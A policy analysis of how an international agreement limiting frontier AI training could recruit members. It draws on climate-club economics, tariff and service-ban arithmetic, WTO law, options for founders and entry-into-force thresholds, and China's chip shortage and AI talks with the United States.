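*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. Its model also allows retaliation, yet every country joins as long as the carbon price isn't too high. The highest price that every country accepts is $36 if the EU starts the club, $53 if the EU and the United States start it together, and $89 if China is also a founder. The results probably differ because the founders in this model commit first and don't reconsider as others decide, and because they charge much heavier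 tariffs, around 17% for a typical product.

Even heavier tariffs would not bring in every state. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best climate club would impose a 50% tariff on outsiders and set a carbon price of $110, and that Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, all fossil fuel producers, would still stay out. The equivalent in AI would be a state whose economy or security depended on its frontier companies.

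Finding founders with everything such a club needs is also difficult. *Effective climate clubs require ambition, leverage and insulation* argues that members must want strict limits, have power over the outsiders' exports, and be able to withstand retaliation, and finds that these qualities don't necessarily occur together. An AI agreement could face the same problem if the governments keenest on limits had small markets, or sold much of what they made to the states they hoped to recruit.

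These models can't be used to determine what tariff would support a limit on frontier AI, but they suggest that the rate depends on how strict the limit is. Common safety standards might resemble a carbon price of $25, where costs are modest and a modest tariff could outweigh them. A long ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be closer to a price of $100 or more. The models also assume that each extra ton of carbon does about the same harm. If one reckless AI project is enough to cause a catastrophe, a club that recruits 13 of 15 regions may achieve very little. Nordhaus's model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he notes would raise different design problems.

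### Banning AI services from outside the agreement

MIRI's plan includes import bans on AI services from non-members. MIRI expects economic pressure to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A separate proposal for middle powers would start with similar bans and escalate to full economic isolation.

Members could enforce a service ban through companies under their jurisdiction. App stores would remove the outsider's chatbot, banks would refuse its subscription payments, cloud companies would stop reselling its models, and government departments would stop buying them. Some individuals would get around this with a virtual private network, which hides where a user is. But most large businesses, which bring in much of the revenue, wouldn't take the risk.

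The ban would need a rule for deciding where an AI service comes from. A company in a non-member state could rent chips in one member country, register a subsidiary in a second and sell to customers in a third. If the rule were based only on the seller's address, almost anyone could evade the ban. Members would do better to base it on where the developer trained the model and whether inspectors had approved the training run. A foreign company that trained in a member state under the limits could then sell everywhere, and some of its work would come under inspection.

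A ban of this kind hurts only states that export AI services, not those whose companies sell only at home or whose AI programmes are military. It has the same weakness as the carbon duties that Nordhaus rejected, because most of what makes an AI programme valuable or dangerous may never be sold abroad.

Denying market access is largely ineffective against freely downloadable models. When people in a member state run such a model on their own computers, no foreign company is providing a service, and there may be no payment to block. Members could forbid their cloud companies to host the model and their businesses to use it, but they couldn't recall the copies already on people's machines. These bans would also put little pressure on the developer, which earns nothing from the downloads and would lose money only on related sales, such as paid support or a hosted version.

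Members could try to go further and ban goods that foreign companies had designed or made with an unapproved model, as the proposal for certifying states suggests. They would face the same problem that the ozone treaty's members had with circuit boards, because inspecting a car, for example, would not reveal which AI had helped to design it. Certifying whole countries would avoid such inspections, but it would make the measure close to a general trade penalty.

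### The EU AI Act as a condition of sale

The European Union already makes access to its market conditional on following AI rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

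Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

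The EU AI Act gives companies a reason to comply but gives their governments almost no reason to join an international agreement. An American developer that meets the Act's requirements can sell in the EU even if the US government rejects every international limit on AI, and a developer from a country with excellent laws must still meet the same requirements. To recruit states, the EU would have to add an incentive tied to membership, such as easier approval for models from countries in the agreement.

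A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that handled images, citing unpredictable regulation. It could still train and sell the model elsewhere. Withdrawal is less attractive when the market is larger, so the same conditions would be more effective if several large economies applied them together.

### World Trade Organization rules and the security exception

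Most states inside and outside an AI agreement would belong to the WTO. WTO members must normally treat one another equally and keep tariffs within the ceilings each has promised. A tariff on all of a country's goods because it stayed outside an AI agreement would usually break both rules. Nordhaus thought it unwise to try to justify his tariff under the existing exceptions and proposed amending trade law instead. But every WTO member, including the states that would face the tariff, must accept any change to the equal-treatment rule.

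A ban on AI services is easier to defend. The WTO guarantees access for foreign services only in sectors that a government has agreed to open, and it allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect public order or human life. In 2005 its judges accepted that American bans on online gambling were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost part of the case because it hadn't shown that the bans also applied to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to apply the same limits to their own companies as to foreign ones.

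They would also have to accept more than one way of achieving safety. In a dispute over shrimp caught in nets that drowned sea turtles, WTO judges ruled against an American import ban in 1998 because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as America's own. They accepted a more flexible version in 2001. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) concludes from this case that a club must admit goods from countries that reach its goal by other means. A ban on AI services based purely on membership would be vulnerable to a WTO challenge. It would stand a better chance if it exempted non-members that comply with the agreement's rules, as the ozone treaty does.

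The same article argues that WTO judges would uphold its proposed club, though it acknowledges unsettled questions. Vidigal and Venzke's *Of False Conflicts and Real Challenges* likewise argues that claims of a conflict between trade law and climate measures overlook many past rulings. That seems a fair legal defense of a ban on the dangerous product, but it helps much less with a tariff on goods that have no obvious connection to AI safety, such as shoes.

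Governments might instead rely on the WTO's security exception. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed situations, such as trade in arms or an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the exception against Ukraine but ruled that panels could review whether an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels rejected America's claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs met that test. An outside state's secret race towards superintelligence might qualify as an emergency, but it would be much harder to argue that one existed if a friendly state had merely declined to sign.

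A weak legal case may not stop a powerful member from imposing tariffs. The United States maintains that each government judges its own security needs, and it appealed the 2022 WTO rulings to a body that has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. In April 2025 it put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from most countries, and no WTO ruling stopped it. Smaller members would take a greater risk by ignoring WTO rules, because they rely on those rules for protection against larger economies. An unlawful tariff would also give the outside state a defensible reason to retaliate.

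### A 3% tariff and the reply to it

Tarland, an invented state, would have to spend $15 billion a year to comply with an AI agreement. The members ban its AI services, which costs its companies $9 billion a year in profit. If lifting the ban is the only benefit of joining, Tarland stays out, because complying would cost $6 billion a year more than the ban does.

The members then add a 3% tariff on the $400 billion of goods they buy from Tarland each year. This raises Tarland's cost of staying out by up to $12 billion, to as much as $21 billion, so Tarland joins. The tariff costs Tarland the full $12 billion only if its exporters absorb all of it by cutting their prices. If they absorbed half and members' customers paid the rest, the tariff would cost Tarland $6 billion, and Tarland would be indifferent between joining and staying out.

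Now suppose Tarland retaliates with a tariff on the $300 billion of goods it buys from the members. Exporters on both sides absorb the tariffs in full, and the amount of trade doesn't change.

| Tarland's tariff | Tarland's yearly cost of staying out | What it does | Members' yearly gain from the two tariffs if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 billion | Joins | $12 billion |
| 2% | $15 billion | Could do either | $6 billion |
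| 3% | $12 billion | Stays out | $3 billion |
| 4% | $9 billion | Stays out | Nothing |
| 5% | $6 billion | Stays out | −$3 billion |

Members stop gaining from the tariffs when Tarland charges 4%. In practice they would stop sooner, because tariffs reduce trade and the members' own customers would lose the banned AI services. The penalty fails as a recruiting tool even earlier, when Tarland charges more than 2%. The members might accept losses for a year or two if they expected Tarland to give in, but Tarland could also accept losses if it expected the members to give in.

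The members could also raise their own tariff. If Tarland matched every increase, each percentage point would cost it $4 billion and bring back $3 billion, so they would need a tariff above 6% to get it to join. This advantage exists only because the members buy more from Tarland than they sell to it. If trade were balanced at $400 billion each way, matching tariffs would cancel out however high they were, and Tarland would face only the $9 billion cost of the service ban.

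The size of the group matters even more. If the members made up only a quarter of this market, the service ban and a 3% tariff would together cost Tarland $5.25 billion a year. The members would need a tariff of nearly 13% to make joining worthwhile for Tarland, even if it never retaliated.

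## Choosing the founding members and the threshold for entry into force

The tariff that worked against Tarland failed when the members made up only a quarter of its market. An agreement therefore needs founders who can pressure the states they want to bring in next. It also needs an entry-into-force threshold, the number or weight of states that must join before the agreement binds any of them.

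Three published plans propose different founders. One starts with the United States and China, another with the United States and its allies, and the third with a group of middle powers, meaning countries with sizeable economies that don't lead in frontier AI.

### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because a halt that left either out wouldn't last. Neither can easily force the other to stop. Each can mainly offer its own restraint, which no smaller state can match. An appendix to the draft sketches how the two might proceed, described as a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

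| Stage | The United States and China | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce certain uses of AI, promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, and start tracking chips | Hold first talks |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on high-risk systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs | Start voluntary reports in a standard format |
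| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research facilities |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | Join it |

Two later stages would involve solving the safety problems during the halt and then building superintelligence under controls. The talks and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 look like parts of the first two stages.

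If either government refuses during the first three stages, the sequence stops, because no other state can take its place. The other government has lost little by then, since it has mostly made declarations and shared reports. A third state's refusal after stage four matters much less, because the founders could cut that state off from chips and both of their markets, and it would have no rival great power to turn to.

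Joining would also be cheap. Only states with a seat on the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, and MIRI expects the founders to do much of the early monitoring. But a smaller state would have little influence over the rules. Britain, for example, could not play the United States off against China if the two had already agreed.

### The United States and its allies first

O'Keefe would start with the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. They have leverage over one another because none controls every step. The group might begin as an export control club like CoCom, through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Members would write common safety standards into their own laws and assess one another's compliance.

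O'Keefe would admit most states willing to keep the group's commitments. The group would have the most leverage over countries that import chips, since they would lose their supply if they refused to join. Taiwan and the Netherlands could each demand major concessions for joining, because the group couldn't replace either one's step in the chip supply chain.

The plan would end if the United States refused to join, because its allies have few of the developers the plan is meant to regulate. The Trump administration's hostility to global AI rules makes the United States the state currently most likely to refuse. Pax Silica has already brought together many of the states O'Keefe has in mind, but only to cooperate on supply chains.

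O'Keefe leaves open whether China and other non-democracies could join. The allies have less left to threaten China with because they already restrict chip sales to it. If China stayed out, the allies would be paying for safety measures that a major competitor could skip. O'Keefe also warns that the plan works best when private companies do most frontier development. Governments may be less willing to restrain their own AI projects.

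### Middle powers first

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have published a plan that needs neither superpower at the start. They argue that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence and can't stop one alone. Without a plan, such a country is left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning and that the winner's AI won't kill everyone.

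Under the plan, middle powers would adopt limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft, and then press all other states to do the same. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also set red lines for AI research, with a penalty for each. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence, a claim as legally doubtful as MIRI's version.

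All members would impose each penalty at the same time. An outsider would know in advance which penalty it would face for crossing a line, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group instead of on the first member to act.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, governments could show one another that they were willing to act, but they would not have to provoke a superpower or pay for sanctions too weak to work. Conjecture and ControlAI expect the group to keep growing after that, because each new member increases the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually, one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone.

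They doubt that economic pressure would be enough late in the race. A superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept huge temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even full isolation might not stop it. They think members would then probably need more extreme measures. The plan would therefore depend on threatening force against nuclear-armed states in the situation it most needs to prevent.

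Members could also be pressured one at a time. In an online discussion, one of the plan's authors conceded that its first version did not address American offers and threats to individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for any that defected. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan for admitting how much such a strategy would require, but considers it impossible to sell because it has no off-ramps and greatly rewards any member that defects. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

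Forethought proposes a deal that could tempt such a defector. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and diplomatic support in return for guaranteed access to its best AI, and would threaten to supply China instead if Washington refused. Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. South Korea, for instance, can use its memory chips to demand restraint or to secure access, but it would struggle to do both.

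If the United States and China both refused to join, the members would be sanctioning about 43% of the world economy while the projects they feared continued.

### Who could meet the 20% threshold

Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses IMF projections, puts world output in 2026 at about $123.6 trillion. Members would need a combined output of 20% of that, or about $24.7 trillion. The UN put the world's population at 8.09 billion in 2023, so members would also need a combined population of about 1.62 billion, again 20%.

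The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea are obvious candidates to found such a group. They have a combined GDP of roughly $35 trillion but only about 730 million people, almost 900 million short of the population threshold.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and South Korea | 28% | 9% | No |
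| These five and India | 32% | 27% | Yes |
| These five and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 32% | 21% | Yes |
| These five and the United States | 54% | 13% | No |
| The United States and China | 43% | 22% | Yes |

India could close the gap alone, which would let it demand a great deal for its signature. But it might not want to sign, since it joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Without India, the five would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. If any of those four refused, the five would have to make up the difference with smaller countries.

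The EU is nearly as hard to replace. If it stayed out, the other four founders, India and those four large developing countries would together have less than 18% of world GDP. The treaty should also specify how to measure GDP, because adjusting for price differences between countries would lower the five founders' share to around 22%, uncomfortably close to the threshold.

A bigger problem is that neither GDP nor population measures power over AI. Taiwan has under 1% of the world's output and about 0.3% of its people, so it would hardly help a coalition reach the threshold. But its chip factories would be worth far more to the members than another 200 million people.

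### Why coalitions stop growing

Conjecture and ControlAI expect a coalition to grow once it passes the threshold. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why many coalitions would stall instead. No court can make a state join a treaty, so a coalition lasts only if no member would gain by leaving, and it grows only if some outsider would gain by joining.

His model fits the earlier example of ten states, in which each state that stops its AI programme makes all ten safer by 3 and loses 10. Three members would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they would do better to abandon the agreement. Four members would each gain 12 and lose 10, a net gain of 2. If one of the four left, the other three would give up too, so the state that left would lose that net gain. But a fifth state has no reason to join, because it already gains 12 without stopping its programme, and as a member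 it would gain 15 and lose 10, a net gain of only 5.

In this model, the number of members is the first whole number above the ratio of the cost of stopping to the safety that each stop brings. Here the ratio is 10 ÷ 3, so there are four members. Changing the cost gives an unwelcome result.

| Cost of stopping | States that join | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
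| 4 | 2 | 260 | 52 |
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 80 |
| 19 | 7 | 110 | 77 |
| 28 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

All states join an agreement only when cooperation is barely worthwhile. When stopping the restricted activity requires little sacrifice, a couple of states will do it without the rest, so the others have little reason to join. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty avoided this problem partly because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did, and partly because the treaty threatened outsiders with trade sanctions.

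Later work is more optimistic about coalition size. Karp and Simon (2012) found that the earlier result depends on the particular formulas economists had chosen, and that large coalitions can be stable even when there is much to gain from cooperating. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022), a small coalition can grow over time if its members cooperate only partially. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that the basic model allows at most three members and that adding trade can allow more, but does not find that the larger groups cut emissions further. Barrett's version also assumes identical states and a benefit that nobody can keep from outsiders, whereas an AI agreement could have unequal members and exclusive benefits.

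### How a threshold can tip states into joining

Suppose each member of the ten-state agreement also offers access to other members and penalizes outsiders. For a state deciding whether to join, gaining that access and avoiding those penalties is worth a total of 1.5 per existing member. If the existing members stay, the state's gain from joining depends on how many there are.

| Existing members | Gain from joining |
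|---|---|
| 3 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 6.5 |

An agreement that took effect with four members wouldn't grow, because a fifth state would lose 1 by joining. If it took effect only with six, each of the six would want to stay and the other four would want to join. No state would take a risk by ratifying first, because the agreement wouldn't bind anyone until the sixth state had ratified.

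A threat to abandon the agreement unless all ten states join would not be believable. It would make each state choose between a gain of 20 and nothing, even without the access and penalties. But if one state refused, the other nine could still gain 17 each by going ahead without it. They would be tempted to change the rule, and the holdout would then gain 27 while giving up nothing. Barrett's theory rules out such threats because governments can always renegotiate. With four required and no access or penalties, the threat is believable, since three states would lose by carrying on alone.

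Barrett also points out that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require. He suggests that thresholds usually serve more to help willing states act together than to deter free-riders.

### Thresholds that were met, and the test ban

Past treaties have set their thresholds in very different ways.

| Treaty | Who had to join | Time to enter into force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals | Just over a year |
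| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | About four years |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 states, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | About seven years |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of the world's emissions | Under a year |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The Paris Agreement entered into force fastest. The United States and China, with about 38% of the world's emissions between them, joined on the same day in September 2016. India and the EU followed within five weeks. The agreement let every government choose its own target, so joining was much less of a burden than accepting a limit on AI training would be.

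The test-ban treaty can't take effect until every state on a named list has ratified it. Negotiators listed states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, because a ban without the nuclear powers would have achieved little. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but nine on the list are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of the nine could keep the treaty out of force even if the other eight ratified. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but its inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site until it takes effect.

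A percentage threshold can also give one state a veto. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the remaining industrial countries had about 64% of the relevant emissions. Russia accounted for 17 points of that, so the others could not reach the 55% required for entry into force without it. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the WTO. India would be in a similar position under the 20% population rule.

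### Joining and then obeying

A state that helps to reach the threshold by joining may still cheat afterwards. A simple model from August 2026 treats joining and cheating as separate decisions. It describes AI developers, but most of it can be applied to states.

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and obey | V − C − hF |
| Join and cheat in secret | V + G − H − pF |
| Stay out | 0 |

V is the value of membership and C the cost of complying. G is the extra gain from cheating, H the cost of hiding it, and F the loss from a sanction. A member that cheats faces the sanction with probability p, and an honest member faces it by mistake with probability h.

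Obeying is better for a state than cheating if (p − h)F is greater than G + C − H, and better than staying out if V is greater than C + hF. A harsher sanction therefore discourages cheating but also makes honest states warier of joining. Better detection discourages cheating without that drawback.

With the model's illustrative values (C = 0.2, G = 0.35, H = 0.1, p = 50% and h = 6%), a sanction must impose a loss of more than 1.02 to deter cheating. V rises in proportion to the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers and can verify, reaching 0.8 at full coverage. If the sanction imposes a loss of 1.46, states gain from joining only when coverage is above 36%, so they would lose by joining an agreement that took effect with less.

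The arithmetic is correct, but two of the assumptions favor the agreement too much. The first is that staying out is always worth zero, which is reasonable only if V excludes the safety that outsiders also enjoy. If V includes that safety and it is worth 0.4 at full coverage, the coverage needed doubles to 72%. If it is worth more than about 0.51, no level of coverage is enough.

The second concerns the sanction. A government can fine a company heavily, but expelling a state only takes away the value of its membership. In this example that value is at most 0.8, less than the 1.02 needed to deter cheating. Expulsion could still be enough at full coverage if inspectors caught more than 62% of cheats, but at 60% coverage they would have to catch practically all of them. Otherwise, members would need penalties harsher than expulsion, such as a chip embargo that treats cheats worse than states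 that never joined.

The 36% figure is only an illustration, but a coalition of middle powers would struggle to reach even that. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a group without the United States could cover no more than 29%.

### Setting the threshold

Drafters can start by finding the smallest group whose members would all rather stay than leave, even if nobody else joined. In the ten-state example with access and penalties, that group has six states. Drafters should estimate the benefits cautiously, because an agreement that takes effect too early could lose members before it attracts new ones.

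They should then remove each likely refuser in turn and check whether the others could still reach the threshold. If they couldn't, that state has a veto. A veto may be acceptable for a state whose absence would make the limits pointless, but India's large population alone is not a good reason to give it one.

Different parts of the agreement could enter into force at different thresholds. Reporting rules could start with five members, since they place little burden on members and build trust. Trade restrictions could wait until the members had 20% of world GDP and controlled at least two steps of the chip supply chain. Training limits could wait for members with 80% of the world's AI computing power, so that nobody would have to stop while the largest developers carried on. The 80% threshold could not be met without the United States, but it could narrowly be met without China, which had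 roughly two million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or 13%. A threshold of 90% would require both countries.

A threshold is probably too high if ratifications come close to it and then stop, while the same one or two governments ask for favours in return for ratifying. The agreement could let the states that have ratified vote to lower the threshold after two years. But some governments would then wait for the vote, so the clause should set a minimum threshold.

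If the threshold is too low, the agreement takes effect, but then no important state joins in the first year or two, AI companies move their work to non-members, and the founders start asking for exemptions from their own rules.

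## Whether China and other states with large AI industries would join

An agreement covering nearly all of the world's AI computing power would need both the United States and China. Neither government has agreed to limit how its companies train models. The participation test, which weighs access (A), avoided penalties (P) and extra safety (R) against the burden of complying (C), helps show what might persuade them to agree.

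This section starts with China because it has the largest AI industry outside the United States. The size of A for China depends mostly on how much it needs foreign chips.

### China's shortage of chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output for the year will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will make. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

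Memory is Huawei's biggest constraint. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
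| Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 50% |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 16% |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 5% |

About a third of the chips Huawei makes this year depend on foreign memory that it may not be able to get next year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output by then.

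Processors are less of a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own before 2030. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips.

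Huawei's software is also immature. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

China makes up some of the shortage by other means. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's computing power. Smuggling accounts for a good part of this. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

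### What China did when the United States offered chips

Such a shortage should make China an eager buyer. The Trump administration tested this, more or less by accident, when it let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In return, Nvidia had to pay the US government 25% of the revenue, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. US vetting of the buyers was poor, and the listed address of one approved company was an empty building.

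The Chinese government then held up the imports. In July it reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of the imported chips to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should run finished models on Chinese chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted only to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

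By the autumn, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Together they have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year. If the Chinese government cared only about catching up quickly, it would have let them in.

Chinese companies clearly want Nvidia's advanced chips. At the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market, or over $110,000 per chip. That was three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that American rules allow.

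Access to chips is worth much more to China's AI companies than to its government, which would decide whether to join an agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that orders are scarce because Beijing restricts them.

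This episode is weak evidence of what China would do for better chips, because the H200 is two generations old and the United States asked for money rather than limits on AI. Trump has since suggested that Nvidia could sell China its stronger Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Beijing expects to get Blackwell chips anyway, it has no reason to accept training limits in exchange for them.

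The United States has also tightened its export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close a route through which Chinese companies rented American chips abroad. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, so renting these chips abroad evidently matters to China.

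### A gap of about three months

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, is about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity between open and closed models at six to seven months. Both figures probably understate the American lead, because companies sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos earlier this year.

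China has an eighth of the world's computing power but stays close to the frontier, partly because a laboratory that knows an approach works can skip many failed experiments. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

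The small gap between American and Chinese models makes China harder to recruit in two ways. Access to members' newest models is worth little to China, because Chinese users can wait a few months for something similar. China would also be giving up a programme that could plausibly take the lead. But the small gap also gives China a stronger reason to join. The United States has more reason to stop if its closest competitor stops too, so China's decision could secure American restraint.

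China has also started to treat its own AI as worth withholding. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use one through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

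The proposal would not slow training at any Chinese laboratory or restrict the downloadable models that have spread furthest. But an agreement on frontier AI would require its members to keep dangerous systems from outsiders, and a Chinese licensing office would already be doing some of that work. This would lower C a little and give China something to offer or refuse in negotiations.

### Talks between the United States and China

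In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI between the two countries produced little else until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a regular dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

He and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. In September statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), their governments promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a channel for AI incidents.

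*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out China's aims for the second round of talks with the United States. China wants the two sides to agree on what counts as a major AI risk, which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to do so. It also wants more countries to take part in AI governance. Bessent expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

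These lists overlap a lot, but neither includes a limit on training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The United States and China have kept chips out of the discussion as far as possible. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommended discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That is sensible for a first conversation, but members can't offer chips in exchange for restraint if the two subjects can't be discussed together. Bessent and He could link them, because officials are preparing the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks.

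Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Some observers think China gains from continuing the talks. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, says Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

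### Leverage or self-sufficiency

China's dependence on foreign chips may give a club of chip suppliers real power over it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. It also estimates that China could not match three million H200s with its own chips until 2028 or 2029. Trade could add to this leverage, as MIRI argues, but only the United States and its allies could use it against China.

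The opposite reading is that every restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips. CXMT, its largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that this will reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese suppliers were projected to take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China would probably have built this industry anyway, but perhaps more slowly if its companies could have kept buying from Nvidia.

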